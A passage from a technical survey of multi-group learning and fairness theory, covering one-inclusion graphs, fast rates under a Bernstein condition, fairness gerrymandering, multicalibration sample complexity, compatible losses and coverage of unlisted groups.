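The proof uses a different record of errors. For each pair of a labelling $c$ and a group $g$, the record is 1 where $c$ errs inside $g$, 0 where $c$ is right, and "unspecified" where $c$ errs outside $g$. Suppose these records can show every pattern of zeros and ones on some set of points. The all-ones pattern requires a group that contains the whole set. $C$ can then label the set in every possible way within that group, so the set has at most $d$ points. A known theorem about partially specified functions completes the argument but introduces the second logarithm. Bergam and colleagues report that commercial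 AI tools produced this proof and the proof of the lower bound.

### Predicting one left-out label

For a single group, the classical way to avoid the logarithm is the one-inclusion graph of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. It is a method for leave-one-out transductive learning, in which the learner sees $n$ inputs and all their labels except one, chosen at random, and has to predict the missing label. The inputs can be arbitrary.

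Each labelling that the class allows on the $n$ inputs is a node of the graph, and an edge joins two labellings that differ on exactly one input. If that input's label is missing, the known labels fit both ends of the edge, and the learner has to choose between them. We draw its choice as an arrow pointing to the predicted labelling. Each arrow leaving the true labelling is an error, so the error rate is the number of these arrows divided by $n$.

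Suppose three patients have different blood oxygen readings, and each rule in the class flags readings below some threshold. The rules can flag none of the patients, the one with the lowest reading, the two with the lowest readings or all three, so the graph is a line of four nodes. If the learner always predicts the labelling with fewer flags, no node has more than one outgoing arrow, and the error rate is at most 1/3. In general, Haussler and colleagues showed that for a class of VC dimension $d$, the arrows can be chosen so that at most $d$ leave any node.

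With i.i.d. data, the new case is equally likely to be any of the $n + 1$ cases, so the expected error on it is at most $d/(n+1)$, with no logarithm. This bounds only the average over samples. *The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) shows that for any practically interesting VC class, some versions of the algorithm achieve the optimal average error but have no better high-probability guarantee than Markov's inequality provides. That guarantee is the average multiplied by $1/\delta$, a factor of 20 for $\delta = 0.05$.

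The March paper by Bergam and colleagues extends the graph to many groups. An error counts towards $g$ only if the left-out input is in $g$, so each group has its own set of relevant edges. The paper claims an expected mass-weighted risk of at most $d_H/(n+1)$ for any group fixed in advance, which would remove the logarithm from the oblivious guarantee. The proof needs a single set of arrows that stays within every group's limit, with each limit calculated as if the other groups did not exist.

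The October paper gives a counterexample to that step. It has $k$ groups and one input for each pair of groups, so every input belongs to exactly two groups. The permitted labellings fall into $k$ types. In a labelling of type $i$, changing the label of the input shared by groups $i$ and $j$ gives a permitted labelling of type $j$, while changing any other label gives a labelling that is not permitted. Each permitted labelling is therefore a node with $k - 1$ edges.

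The edges relevant to group $i$ form separate stars, each with a labelling of type $i$ at its centre. A learner for group $i$ alone can point every arrow towards the centre, so that no node has more than one outgoing arrow. But the whole graph has $(k-1)/2$ edges per node, so however the arrows are chosen, some node has at least $(k-1)/2$ outgoing arrows. If that node is of type $i$, all its edges are relevant to group $i$. Choosing the arrows at random does not help, because the same averaging argument applies to the expected number of outgoing arrows.

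With 100 groups there are 4,950 inputs, 99 in each group. A learner that serves only one group makes at most one error when each of that group's 99 inputs is left out in turn. A learner that serves all 100 groups makes an expected 49.5 errors on some group, which is no better than random guessing.

The 1/n claim for oblivious choice is therefore neither proved nor refuted. In the counterexample, each group's 99 inputs can be labelled in every possible way, so $d/n$ would allow up to 99 errors. The labels outside the group let the single-group learner do much better than that. The October paper lists only the bound with a logarithm for oblivious choice.

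Bergam and colleagues call the ratio between the best error achievable on a group when all groups matter and the best achievable for that group alone the price of multi-group learning. For disjoint groups in the transductive setting the price is exactly 1. The worst cases, up to constants, are:

| Setting | Known lower bound on the price | Known upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Transductive | $\min(\lvert G\rvert, \sqrt{n})$ | $\min(\lvert G\rvert, \sqrt{n})$ |
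| i.i.d., group fixed in advance | 1 | $\ln n$ |
| i.i.d., all groups at once | $\ln n$ | $\ln^2 n$ |

Two methods give the transductive upper bound. The first directs each edge by a weighted vote of the groups it is relevant to, with more weight for groups whose optimum is small, and is within a factor of $|G|$ of every group's optimum. The second repeatedly removes a node that has few remaining edges for every group, relative to that group's optimum, and directs those edges away from it. This method is within a factor of $2\sqrt{n}$ of every group's optimum.

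The two settings differ so much because an adversary can choose the inputs in the transductive setting, but only the distribution from which they are randomly drawn in the i.i.d. setting. A good transductive method always yields a method that does well on average on i.i.d. data, but the reverse does not hold, so the much weaker transductive guarantees do not contradict the i.i.d. bounds.

### Fast rates without perfect predictors

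Few real groups have a perfect predictor. Sun and colleagues found a weaker condition under which the sleeping-experts predictor still has an error of order $1/(nP(g))$. This condition allows the best member of $H$ on a group to make errors.

Let $h_g$ be the best predictor in $H$ for the group. Consider any weighting $q$ of the pairs of a group and a predictor. On a case $(x, y)$, let $Z_q$ be the average loss of the awake pairs under these weights, minus the loss of $h_g$. The group satisfies the Bernstein condition with constant $B_g$ if

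$$\mathbb{E}[Z_q^2 \mid x \in g] \le B_g\,\mathbb{E}[Z_q \mid x \in g] \quad \text{for every weighting } q.$$

The expectation on the right is the excess conditional risk of the weighted mixture. Under this condition, a mixture with nearly the same risk as $h_g$ must also have nearly the same losses on individual cases. Comparisons between the two therefore become less noisy as the mixture's risk approaches that of $h_g$.

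The Bernstein condition reduces both sources of error in the earlier proof, regret and random fluctuation. Let $E$ be $nP(g)$ times the excess conditional risk of the final predictor. The fluctuation was of order $\sqrt{nP(g)}$ because the proof used only that each round's loss difference is at most 1. Under the condition, the total variance is at most $B_g E$, so the fluctuation is of order $\sqrt{B_g E}$, up to logarithms.

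The regret shrinks in the same way. The earlier argument replaced the sum of squared loss differences by $n_g$. Keeping the squares gives a regret of order $\sqrt{\ln N \sum_t r_t^2}$, plus a term of order $\ln N$, where $r_t$ is the difference between the algorithm's loss and that of $h_g$ in round $t$. The sum of squares is also about $B_g E$ or less. Without constants, the two parts together give

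$$E \le \sqrt{B_g E \ln N} + \ln N, \qquad \text{so} \qquad E \text{ is at most of order } (B_g + 1)\ln N.$$

Dividing by $nP(g)$ gives the fast rate. The full result, for any group that meets the condition, is an excess conditional risk of order

$$(B_g + 1)\,\frac{\ln(|G||H|) + \ln\big((\ln n)/\delta\big)}{nP(g)}.$$

The learner does not need to know $B_g$, or even which groups satisfy the condition. The same predictor keeps the square-root rate on groups that don't satisfy it. Group-realizability is a special case with $B_g = 1$, because the loss of $h_g$ is zero, so $Z_q$ lies between 0 and 1 and $Z_q^2 \le Z_q$.

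A margin condition provides a more realistic example. Suppose that $H$ contains the group's ideal classifier, which predicts the more likely label for every record, and that every record's chance of label 1 is at least $\tau$ away from $1/2$, for some $\tau > 0$. Wherever another predictor disagrees with the ideal one, the squared difference in their losses is 1, and the other predictor's expected loss is higher by at least $2\tau$. The Bernstein condition therefore holds with $B_g = 1/(2\tau)$.

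If every patient at the clinic had a readmission risk of at most 30% or at least 70%, $\tau$ would be 0.2 and $B_g$ would be 2.5, although the ideal classifier could be wrong for up to 30% of patients. With $\tau = 0.05$, $B_g$ is 10, and for three groups and 1,000 predictors, ignoring constants, the fast rate is smaller than the square-root rate once the group has more than about 800 examples. Sun and colleagues also derive intermediate rates, between $1/\sqrt{nP(g)}$ and $1/(nP(g))$, for groups in which label probabilities near 50% occur but are rare.

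### A clear winner on each group is not enough

In the single-group setting, fast rates also follow from a risk gap, meaning that the best predictor beats every other member of the class by at least some fixed amount. For multiple groups, Sun and colleagues show that the Bernstein condition holds with $B_g = 1/\Delta$ if there is a gap of at least $\Delta$ in favour of $h_g$ in every cell of the group (each set of inputs with the same group memberships). They also show that requiring a gap only on each group as a whole is too weak.

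Changing the labels in the earlier example shows why the cells matter. The three equally likely regions and two constant predictors stay the same, but the label is now always $+1$ in the region that belongs only to $g_1$ and always $-1$ in the region that belongs only to $g_2$. In the overlap, the label is $+1$ with probability either $1/2 + \tau$ or $1/2 - \tau$, and the learner does not know which.

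On $g_1$, "always $+1$" has a risk of about 1/4 and "always $-1$" has a risk of about 3/4. On $g_2$ the risks are reversed. Because the gap is large, a learner that only had to predict well on one group would find the better of the two after a few examples.

A learner that serves both groups has to decide what to predict in the overlap. If $+1$ is slightly more likely there, predicting $-1$ gives $g_1$ an excess of $\tau$. If $-1$ is slightly more likely, predicting $+1$ gives $g_2$ the same excess. With 9,000 examples, about 3,000 fall in the overlap, and for $\tau = 0.005$ their majority label is the less likely label about 29% of the time. When $\tau$ is of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, no method can reliably tell the two cases apart, so an excess of that order is unavoidable. For such $\tau$, the Bernstein constant $1/(2\tau)$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$, because the gap in the overlap is $2\tau$.

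The formal lower bound of Sun and colleagues is for a family of distributions in which every group has a risk gap and every single predictor, though not every mixture, satisfies the Bernstein inequality with constant 6. For any learner and any sample size, some distribution in the family leaves an excess conditional risk of at least

$$\frac{1}{14\sqrt{nP(g)}}$$

on some group with probability at least 0.28.

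## Fairness guarantees for many overlapping subgroups

Multi-group learning limits how much worse a predictor does on a group than the best member of $H$. Fairness criteria can also require other properties, such as similar acceptance rates in every group, or risk scores that mean the same thing in every group. These quantities can also be estimated from a sample, so the same kinds of uniform bound apply, and their strength again depends on the group's probability.

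### Fairness gerrymandering

An audit of a few broad groups can miss unfairness to the smaller groups formed by combining them. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. In their example, race and gender are independent, each divides the population in half, and a classifier accepts exactly the black men and the white women.

| Acceptance rate | Men | Women | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
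| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can reject every black woman and every white man and still show no difference in rejection rates when audited by race alone or by gender alone.

Kearns and colleagues therefore take a rich family $G$ of groups defined by protected attributes, and require

$$P(g)\,\big|\Pr(h(x) = 1 \mid x \in g) - \Pr(h(x) = 1)\big| \le \theta \quad \text{for every } g \in G.$$

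The second factor is the group's disparity, the difference between its acceptance rate and the overall rate. Each of the four intersections in the table has probability 1/4 and disparity 1/2, so its weighted disparity is 1/8. A second version of the definition compares false positive rates, so it uses only cases with $y = 0$ and weights the disparity by the probability that a case is in $g$ and has $y = 0$.

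*Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) points out what the weighting does to the formula. Multiplying out turns the left side into

$$\big|\Pr(x \in g,\, h(x) = 1) - P(g)\Pr(h(x) = 1)\big|,$$

which is zero exactly when group membership and acceptance are independent. All three probabilities refer to the whole population. If a sample estimates each of them to within $\varepsilon$, it estimates the weighted disparity to within $3\varepsilon$. Classical uniform convergence then yields the theorem of Kearns and colleagues: with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the empirical and true weighted disparities differ by at most order

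$$\sqrt{\frac{(d_H + d_G)\ln n + \ln(1/\delta)}{n}} \quad \text{for every } h \in H \text{ and } g \in G.$$

Having many groups adds little statistical difficulty. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define about a million groups if every subset of the attributes defines one. For a fixed classifier, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound show that 88,000 records are enough to estimate the share of the population that is both in a group and accepted to within 0.01 for all the groups at once, with probability at least 95%.

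### Auditing as a learning problem

The computation is harder because sixty attributes define about $10^{18}$ groups, too many to check one by one, so an auditor has to search $G$ for a group with a large disparity. Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to weak agnostic learning of $G$, which means finding a member of $G$ that predicts a set of labels somewhat better than chance whenever one exists. Here the labels are the classifier's decisions.

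The theorem concerns classifiers that accept half of the population, for which the link is a short calculation. Let $w$ be the weighted disparity of $g$, with a positive sign if the group's acceptance rate is above average. Use the group to guess decisions, by guessing "accepted" for its members and "rejected" for everyone else. The share of people who are in $g$ and accepted is $P(g)/2 + w$. The share who are outside $g$ and rejected is $(1 - P(g))/2 + w$. Adding the two gives

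$$\Pr(\text{guess is right}) = \frac{1}{2} + 2w.$$

In the example, predicting the decisions from race alone is 50% accurate, while predicting them from whether someone is a black man is 75% accurate. If $w$ is negative, membership in the complement of $g$ predicts the decisions better than chance, so the theorem assumes that $G$ contains the complement of each of its groups.

Auditing is equivalent to agnostic learning, so it is also hard in the worst case. Under standard assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm can audit every distribution, even if the groups are only conjunctions of yes-or-no attributes. In practice, heuristics such as boosting and logistic regression often solve learning problems that are hard in theory, and the equivalence lets an auditor use them. The auditor can train one to predict the classifier's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the heuristic finds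 a group that appears to be treated unfairly, the auditor can use fresh data to confirm the disparity. The classifier may still be unfair even if the heuristic finds no such group, because the heuristic can miss one.

To train a fair classifier, Kearns and colleagues set up a game in which a learner chooses classifiers from $H$ and an auditor chooses groups and penalises the learner for its disparity on them. Each player finds its best move by solving a weighted ERM problem, over $H$ for the learner and over $G$ for the auditor, so the game avoids the joint search over pairs that PREPEND needs. In one version, the learner uses follow-the-perturbed-leader, and after polynomially many rounds the average of its choices is close to the most accurate fair mixture of members of $H$. A simpler version, in which each player responds to the opponent's average past play, is faster per round, but its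 guarantee holds only in the limit.

A fair mixture always exists if $H$ contains a constant classifier, because such a classifier accepts every group at the same rate. If $G$ is very rich, few other mixtures may be fair. If a classifier accepts a share $b$ of the population and $G$ contains the set of accepted people, that set has a weighted disparity of $b(1 - b)$. For $\theta = 0.01$, the classifier must then accept at most about 1% of people or at least about 99%. Rothblum and Yona note more generally that as $G$ grows richer, parity may require trivial predictions or deliberately worse predictions for some groups.

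### Should a small group count for less?

Multiplying by $P(g)$ lets a classifier treat a small group very badly. Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018) object in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* that this gives less weight to minorities, whom discrimination often affects most. They consider a classifier that accepts 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority, and vary the minority's share of the population.

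| Minority's share | Overall acceptance rate | Minority's disparity | Weighted disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.450 | 0.350 | 0.175 |
| 0.10 | 0.730 | 0.630 | 0.063 |
| 0.01 | 0.793 | 0.693 | 0.007 |

As the minority shrinks, its disparity grows, but the weighted disparity falls. With $\theta = 0.01$ the classifier in the last row passes.

Foulds and colleagues propose limiting the ratio between any two groups' probabilities of each outcome, where the groups are all combinations of the protected attributes. In the example, the ratio of acceptance rates is 8 whatever the minority's share. The idea extends a guideline in US employment law, under which an acceptance rate below 80% of another group's is evidence of adverse impact.

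Kearns and colleagues defend the weight on the grounds that a few sampled members are not enough to determine a group's acceptance rate. Suppose that a classifier accepts half of each of 1,000 groups, and that the sample includes ten members of each. By chance, about 21 of the groups will show an acceptance rate of at most 10% or at least 90%. An auditor who acted on every such figure would mostly be correcting noise. Foulds and colleagues concede that dropping the weight from the definition would also remove its generalisation guarantee. *Bias Detection via Maximum Subgroup Discrepancy* (2025) lists subgroups with too few samples among the main obstacles to auditing all intersections of protected attributes.

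Sampling noise justifies a weight of $\sqrt{P(g)}$, but not one as severe as $P(g)$, because the sampling error of a group's acceptance rate is of order $1/\sqrt{nP(g)}$. In a sample of a million people, a minority of 1% has about 10,000 members, and their measured acceptance rate has a standard deviation of 0.003. Sampling error cannot explain a disparity of 0.693 in such a group, yet the definition permits it when $\theta = 0.01$.

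Setting a minimum group probability $\gamma$ makes it clearer which groups the guarantee leaves out. Disparity must be at most $\varepsilon$ for every group with $P(g) \ge \gamma$, and smaller groups are not covered. The uniform theorem for conditional risk supports this guarantee because it applies to acceptances as well as errors. The required sample size is of order $(d_H + d_G)\ln n/(\gamma\varepsilon^2)$, so an organisation can lower $\gamma$ by collecting more data.

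A floor on group size and the weighted definition both work badly when the population consists of many small groups. All of the groups may fall below the floor, and their weighted disparities can be small even when their unweighted disparities are large. Suppose there are 100 disjoint groups of equal size, and a classifier accepts 90% of people in half of the groups and 10% in the others. Everyone belongs to a group with a disparity of 0.4, but no group has a weighted disparity above 0.004. *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) proposes to limit the share of the population that faces a large unweighted disparity, which is 100% in this example. Another remedy is to add unions of groups to $G$. The union of the 50 favoured groups has a weighted disparity of 0.2, which exceeds any reasonable $\theta$.

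### Calibration within every group

Many models return a probability and leave the decision to someone else. Let $f(x)$ be the predicted probability that $y = 1$. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, study two requirements for such a model. The weaker one, now known as multiaccuracy, is that predictions are right on average in each group:

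$$\big|\mathbb{E}[f(x) - y \mid x \in g]\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } g \in G \text{ with } P(g) \ge \gamma.$$

Errors in opposite directions can cancel here. If half of a group receives a prediction of 0.2 and half receives 0.8, while the true rates are 0.3 and 0.7, the average prediction is exactly right and every individual prediction is off by 0.1. Multicalibration excludes this by conditioning on the prediction as well:

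$$\big|\mathbb{E}[y \mid x \in g,\, f(x) = v] - v\big| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every such } g \text{ and every value } v \text{ that is common in } g.$$

Among older patients with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20% should then be readmitted, and the same should hold for the clinic's patients.

Calibration on a few broad groups can still allow discrimination within them. A lender could score every applicant from a poor community at the community's average chance of repayment. The scores would be perfectly calibrated for the community, but the applicants most likely to repay would not get loans. Multicalibration prevents this if $G$ also contains a group made up of those applicants.

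The definition needs a minimum probability for groups and another for predicted values. Let $\psi$ be the smallest share of a group that must receive a predicted value for the definition to apply to that value. With $\psi = 0.1$, the definition can apply to a value given to a tenth of the clinic's older patients, or about 20 of the hospital's 10,000 records. If their true readmission rate is 50%, the measured rate has a standard deviation of 11 percentage points.

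Hébert-Johnson and colleagues construct a multicalibrated predictor by repeated correction. The algorithm looks for a group whose members with predicted value $v$ have an average outcome of $v + \Delta$, where $|\Delta| > \varepsilon$, and changes their prediction to $v + \Delta$. Each correction lowers the mean squared error by $\Delta^2$ times the probability of the affected cases, a reduction of at least $\varepsilon^2\gamma\psi$. The squared error starts at 1 or less, so the algorithm makes at most $1/(\varepsilon^2\gamma\psi)$ corrections.

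This kind of fairness barely reduces accuracy, because every correction also lowers the squared error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any class of predictors, some multicalibrated predictor has a squared error within $6\varepsilon$ of the best in the class. A developer can therefore correct the predictions of an existing model.

Each correction changes which cases share a predicted value, so the categories tested in later rounds depend on the data, and a union bound over a fixed list does not cover them. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use a technique from differential privacy, adding noise to the algorithm's measurements to limit the influence of any single record. This prevents the corrections from overfitting the sample.

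### Measuring calibration and achieving it

Shabat, Cohen and Mansour (2020), in *Sample Complexity of Uniform Convergence for Multicalibration*, separate the measurement of calibration from any particular algorithm. They ask how large a sample must be for the empirical calibration error to be within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, for every predictor in $H$, every group of probability at least $\gamma$, and every range of predictions that covers at least a share $\psi$ of the group. If $H$ is finite and the ranges have width $\lambda$, a sample of order

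$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\gamma\psi}\,\ln\frac{|G||H|}{\delta\lambda}$$

is enough. The expected number of examples in a category is at least $n\gamma\psi$, so this is the usual square-root rate with the category's own count in place of $n$. Shabat and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order $\ln(1/\delta)/(\varepsilon^2\gamma\psi)$, so the dependence on all three quantities is right.

For infinite classes with finitely many predicted values, the graph dimension, an extension of VC dimension to more than two labels, replaces $\ln|H|$. The bound then has $\psi^2$ in the denominator. Applying the theorem for conditional risk with each category as a group would reduce this to $\psi$ but introduce a factor of $\ln n$.

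For $\gamma = 0.02$, $\psi = 0.1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the leading factor is 200,000. Shabat and colleagues convert the bound for the original algorithm to the same parameters and get $1/(\varepsilon^3\gamma^{3/2}\psi^{3/2})$, which is about 89 million. However, the smaller figure is for measuring the calibration of predictors in a given class, while the larger is for producing a calibrated predictor.

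Uniform convergence is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a multicalibrated predictor, as Shabat and colleagues note. It is not sufficient because every predictor in the class may be poor. If $H$ contains only the constant prediction 0.5 and a tenth of a group's members have the outcome, a modest sample establishes that the calibration error is about 0.4. It is not necessary because a class can contain a perfect predictor that the data do not identify. The class of all functions includes the true probability for every record, but also a function that memorises the training labels and looks perfectly calibrated on the sample. Uniform convergence is useful if a finite $H$ contains a multicalibrated predictor, because the analyst can then choose the member with the smallest empirical calibration error.

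How many examples does it take to produce a multicalibrated predictor when no suitable class is given? *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) settles this, up to logarithms, for a mass-weighted measure that adds up the errors over all predicted values:

$$\max_{g \in G}\,\sum_v \Big|\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,\mathbf{1}\{f(x) = v\}\,(v - y)\big]\Big| \le \varepsilon.$$

The number of samples needed scales as $\varepsilon^{-3}$ if the number of groups may grow as a power of $1/\varepsilon$, however small the power, and as $\varepsilon^{-2}$ if the number of groups is fixed.

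For a fixed family of $|G|$ groups, a simple method is to divide the population into the at most $2^{|G|}$ cells the groups define and predict the average outcome in each. This takes a sample of order $2^{|G|}/\varepsilon^2$, which is 80,000 examples for the hospital's three groups at $\varepsilon = 0.01$, ignoring constants. With seven or more groups, $2^{|G|}$ exceeds $1/\varepsilon$, and the general method needs fewer examples, on the order of $\varepsilon^{-3}$, or a million, if we also ignore logarithms. The general method runs an online algorithm over the sample and averages its predictions, as in the sleeping-experts approach, so its output is randomised.

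The lower bound uses about $1/\varepsilon$ equally likely inputs, ignoring logarithms. The probability of label 1 rises from one input to the next, with a hidden shift of order $\varepsilon$, up or down, at each input. Without groups, a constant prediction would be calibrated and the shifts would not matter. The proof constructs a small family of groups whose combinations approximate every rule of the form "all inputs up to this one". Any predictor that is multicalibrated on this family must be accurate enough on most inputs to reveal their hidden shifts. Detecting a shift of order $\varepsilon$ takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples per input, so the $1/\varepsilon$ inputs together require about $1/\varepsilon^3$. The number of groups grows only as a power of $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, and the bound also holds for randomised predictors.

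Multicalibration is therefore statistically harder than multi-group learning, which reaches a mass-weighted excess of $\varepsilon$ with order $\varepsilon^{-2}$ examples. Both need more examples when groups are small, because converting a mass-weighted guarantee into a conditional one means dividing by $\gamma$. For multicalibration, this turns $\varepsilon^{-3}$ into $(\gamma\varepsilon)^{-3}$, or a billion examples for $\gamma = 0.02$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

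### Losses for which one predictor can serve every group

When performance is measured by the average of individual losses, some predictor always meets the multi-group objective, because the best prediction for each record is best for every group that contains it. For other performance measures, such a predictor may not exist, even with unlimited data.

Blum and Lykouris identified the average of the false positive and false negative rates as a loss for which overlapping groups can require conflicting predictions. Under this loss, the best rule for a group flags patients whose risk of readmission is above the group's average, because errors on the rarer outcome count for more. If a patient with a 30% risk belongs to one group with an average risk of 20% and another with an average of 40%, the first group's rule flags the patient and the second group's rule does not, so no prediction is best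 for both groups.

Rothblum and Yona call a loss compatible if, for every distribution, every $H$, every $G$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$, some predictor has loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best member of $H$ on every group. They show that if each single input has a unique best prediction given its chance of label 1, a loss is compatible exactly when a local rule is optimal for it. A local rule computes the prediction for $x$ from only $x$ and its chance of label 1. For squared error, the local rule predicts that chance, and for zero-one loss it predicts the more likely label.

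One direction of the proof is immediate, since a local rule that is optimal for every distribution is optimal on every group. For the other direction, suppose that another predictor $h'$ beats the local rule on some population. Let $G$ contain the whole population and each single input, and let $H$ contain both predictors. A predictor that is optimal on every single-input group must follow the local rule everywhere. It is then worse than $h'$ on the whole population, so no predictor is optimal on every group in $G$.

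Calibration error is not an average of individual losses, but it passes the test because predicting the true probability at every input is calibrated on every group. Some natural combinations of objectives fail. Rothblum and Yona give an example that combines accuracy with a penalty for treating similar individuals differently. Two groups, $S$ and $T$, overlap. Members of the overlap have label 1, but the similarity measure treats them as similar to people who are only in $S$ and have label 0. Accuracy on $T$ requires predicting 1 in the overlap, while the penalty on $S$ requires predicting 0.

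A similar conflict arises when the prediction is a variance. Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, consider two equally likely inputs, one with outcome 1 and the other with outcome 2. Calibration on each input alone requires a predicted variance of 0. But a predictor that returns 0 for both inputs is miscalibrated on the whole population, where the variance is 1/4. Predicting the mean along with the variance separates the two inputs and removes the conflict, but requires a larger sample. Lu and colleagues show that predicting mean, variance and skewness together requires a sample of order $\varepsilon^{-5}$, up to logarithmic factors.

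Compatibility guarantees that a good predictor exists. Rothblum and Yona show that one can be learned from a finite sample if the loss has uniform convergence and $H$ and $G$ are finite. Their algorithm first learns a probability $\tilde p(x)$ for every input, such that outcomes simulated from $\tilde p$ pass each of a list of tests nearly as often as real outcomes do, and vice versa. The test for each group $g$ and each $h \in H$ takes a batch of cases, keeps those in $g$, and checks that the local rule applied to $\tilde p$ does about as well as $h$ on them. Simulated outcomes pass because the local rule is optimal when $\tilde p$ gives the true probabilities. Real outcomes must then pass nearly as often, so the predictor also does about as well as $h$ on $g$ for real outcomes.

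### Prediction sets for overlapping groups

Multi-group learning applies directly to the coverage of prediction sets, because a missed outcome can be counted as a loss on an individual example. Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, first build a separate set predictor $C_g$ for each group, with a miss rate of at most $\beta_g$ on that group. They then take these predictors as the class $H$, use a loss of 1 when the set misses the outcome and 0 otherwise, and run a multi-group algorithm on fresh data. If the algorithm's excess risk on $g$ is at most $\varepsilon_g$, the combined predictor's miss rate on that group is at most $\beta_g + \varepsilon_g$, because $C_g$ is in $H$. With sleeping experts, $\varepsilon_g$ is of order $\sqrt{\ln(|G|/\delta)/n_g}$.

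Deng and colleagues note that the widest-interval method of Barber and colleagues can be too cautious when outcomes vary more in some groups than in others. Their own theorem limits misses but not the size of the prediction sets, because the loss does not depend on size. Small groups remain difficult under either method. If the hospital sets aside 200 records of the clinic's older patients to calibrate a 95% prediction set for them alone, the standard guarantee with $\delta = 0.05$ is only about 86% coverage.

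### Equal error or the best achievable error

A predictor that matched the best rules in $H$ at the hospital would be wrong for 6% of older patients and 12% of older patients at the clinic. Someone who defines fairness as equal error rates would call this a failure, although neither group has any excess error.

Equalising error rates can do harm, though. If no rule can get below 12% for the clinic's older patients, equality requires an error rate of 12% across the whole network, where 4.8% is possible. That adds 720 errors per 10,000 patients without helping the clinic's older patients.

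Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue that unequal error rates need not indicate discrimination. Suppose a forecaster gives a rain probability of 80% for each of ten days in city A and 20% for each of ten days in city B. It rains on eight days in A and two in B, as predicted. On the days that turned out sunny, the average forecast was still 80% in A and 20% in B. This gap doesn't show that the forecaster treated A unfairly, because nobody could have identified the sunny days in advance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make the same argument about Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease that is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Accurate risk predictions may produce more false positives in that population, and lowering the predictions to equalise the rates would mislead the people at risk.

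Foulds and colleagues take the opposing view that differences between groups in measured merit or risk often come from unfair social processes, so a predictor that reproduces them perpetuates the unfairness. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that preferential treatment may sometimes be justified, for instance when past discrimination has lowered a group's salaries. They offer multicalibration as protection only against discrimination that arises while a model learns from given data. These views differ on whether the recorded outcomes are the right target, which no theorem about sampling can settle.

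| Criterion | What it protects in each group | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical parity | An acceptance rate close to the overall rate | Accepting the wrong members of the group |
| Equal false positive rates | People with $y = 0$ from extra false alarms | More missed cases in some groups |
| Multi-group learning | Error close to the best in $H$ for the group | Higher error than in other groups |
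| Multiaccuracy | A correct average prediction | Errors that cancel within the group |
| Multicalibration | The meaning of each predicted value | Coarse predictions, where no group in $G$ exposes them |

### Groups that nobody listed

Hidden stratification is a problem of unlisted groups, and a guarantee over $G$ extends to one of these if some member of $G$ resembles it closely. Let $S$ be the hidden group, $g$ a group in $G$, and $g \triangle S$ the set of cases that belong to one but not the other. Suppose $f$ has an excess conditional risk of at most $\varepsilon$ on $g$. For any $h \in H$, the loss difference between $f$ and $h$ lies between $-1$ and 1, so replacing $g$ by $S$ changes the mass-weighted excess by at most $P(g \triangle S)$. Dividing by $P(S)$ gives

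$$L(f \mid S) - L(h \mid S) \le \frac{P(g)}{P(S)}\,\varepsilon + \frac{P(g \triangle S)}{P(S)}.$$

Hsu states the result for hidden groups with $P(g \triangle S) \le \varepsilon \min(P(g), P(S))$, for which the excess on $S$ is of order $\varepsilon$. The calculation applies even when the record does not determine who is in $S$. For example, $S$ could be the patients who live alone, which the hospital never recorded, as long as some group in $G$ contains almost the same people.

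The resemblance has to be very close. Suppose $S$ and $g$ each have probability 0.02 and share 95% of their members. Then $P(g \triangle S) = 0.002$, and an excess of at most 0.02 on $g$ guarantees only an excess of at most 0.12 on $S$. To keep the additional term at 0.02, the two groups must share 99% of their members. Containing $S$ is not enough, because if $S$ makes up a quarter of $g$, the additional term is 3 and the bound is useless, since $f$ could concentrate its errors on $S$.

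Tosh and Hsu give this as a reason to study rich and even infinite families, which are more likely to contain a good match. But a larger $d_G$ makes the estimates for every group less accurate, and nobody can check the match without knowing $S$.

Multiaccuracy can also cover unlisted groups. In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) correct an existing model using only its outputs and a fairly small labelled sample. They report that this can improve accuracy for a group such as black women even when the algorithm does not receive race or gender, since other features may carry the same information. Their theorem bounds the error on a group $S$ when some function in the auditor's class is close to the correct labels on $S$. This bound also has $P(S)$ in the denominator.

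Tosh and Hsu translate that theorem into the language of multi-group learning, for labels that the input determines. If the auditor's class consists of the products of groups and predictors, and multiaccuracy holds for it with error $\varepsilon$, then

$$L(f \mid g) \le 4\inf_{h \in H} L(h \mid g) + \frac{2\varepsilon}{P(g)}.$$

The factor of 4 makes the bound no better than a coin toss once the best predictor's error reaches 1/8. For the clinic's older patients, with a benchmark of 0.12, the bound is at least 0.48. Some such factor is unavoidable. Tosh and Hsu construct a case in which every label is 1, $h$ is wrong on one rare input, and $f$ is wrong on that input and on a second, equally rare one. Because $h$ gives the two inputs opposite signs, the two errors of $f$ cancel in the multiaccuracy test, and $f$ passes perfectly with twice the error of $h$.

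All of these extensions depend on the recorded features. Rothblum and Yona warn that someone who intends to discriminate against a group could delete the features needed for $G$ to describe it. The guarantee would still hold for the remaining groups, but it might no longer cover the people it was meant to protect.

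## Drawing examples from each group separately

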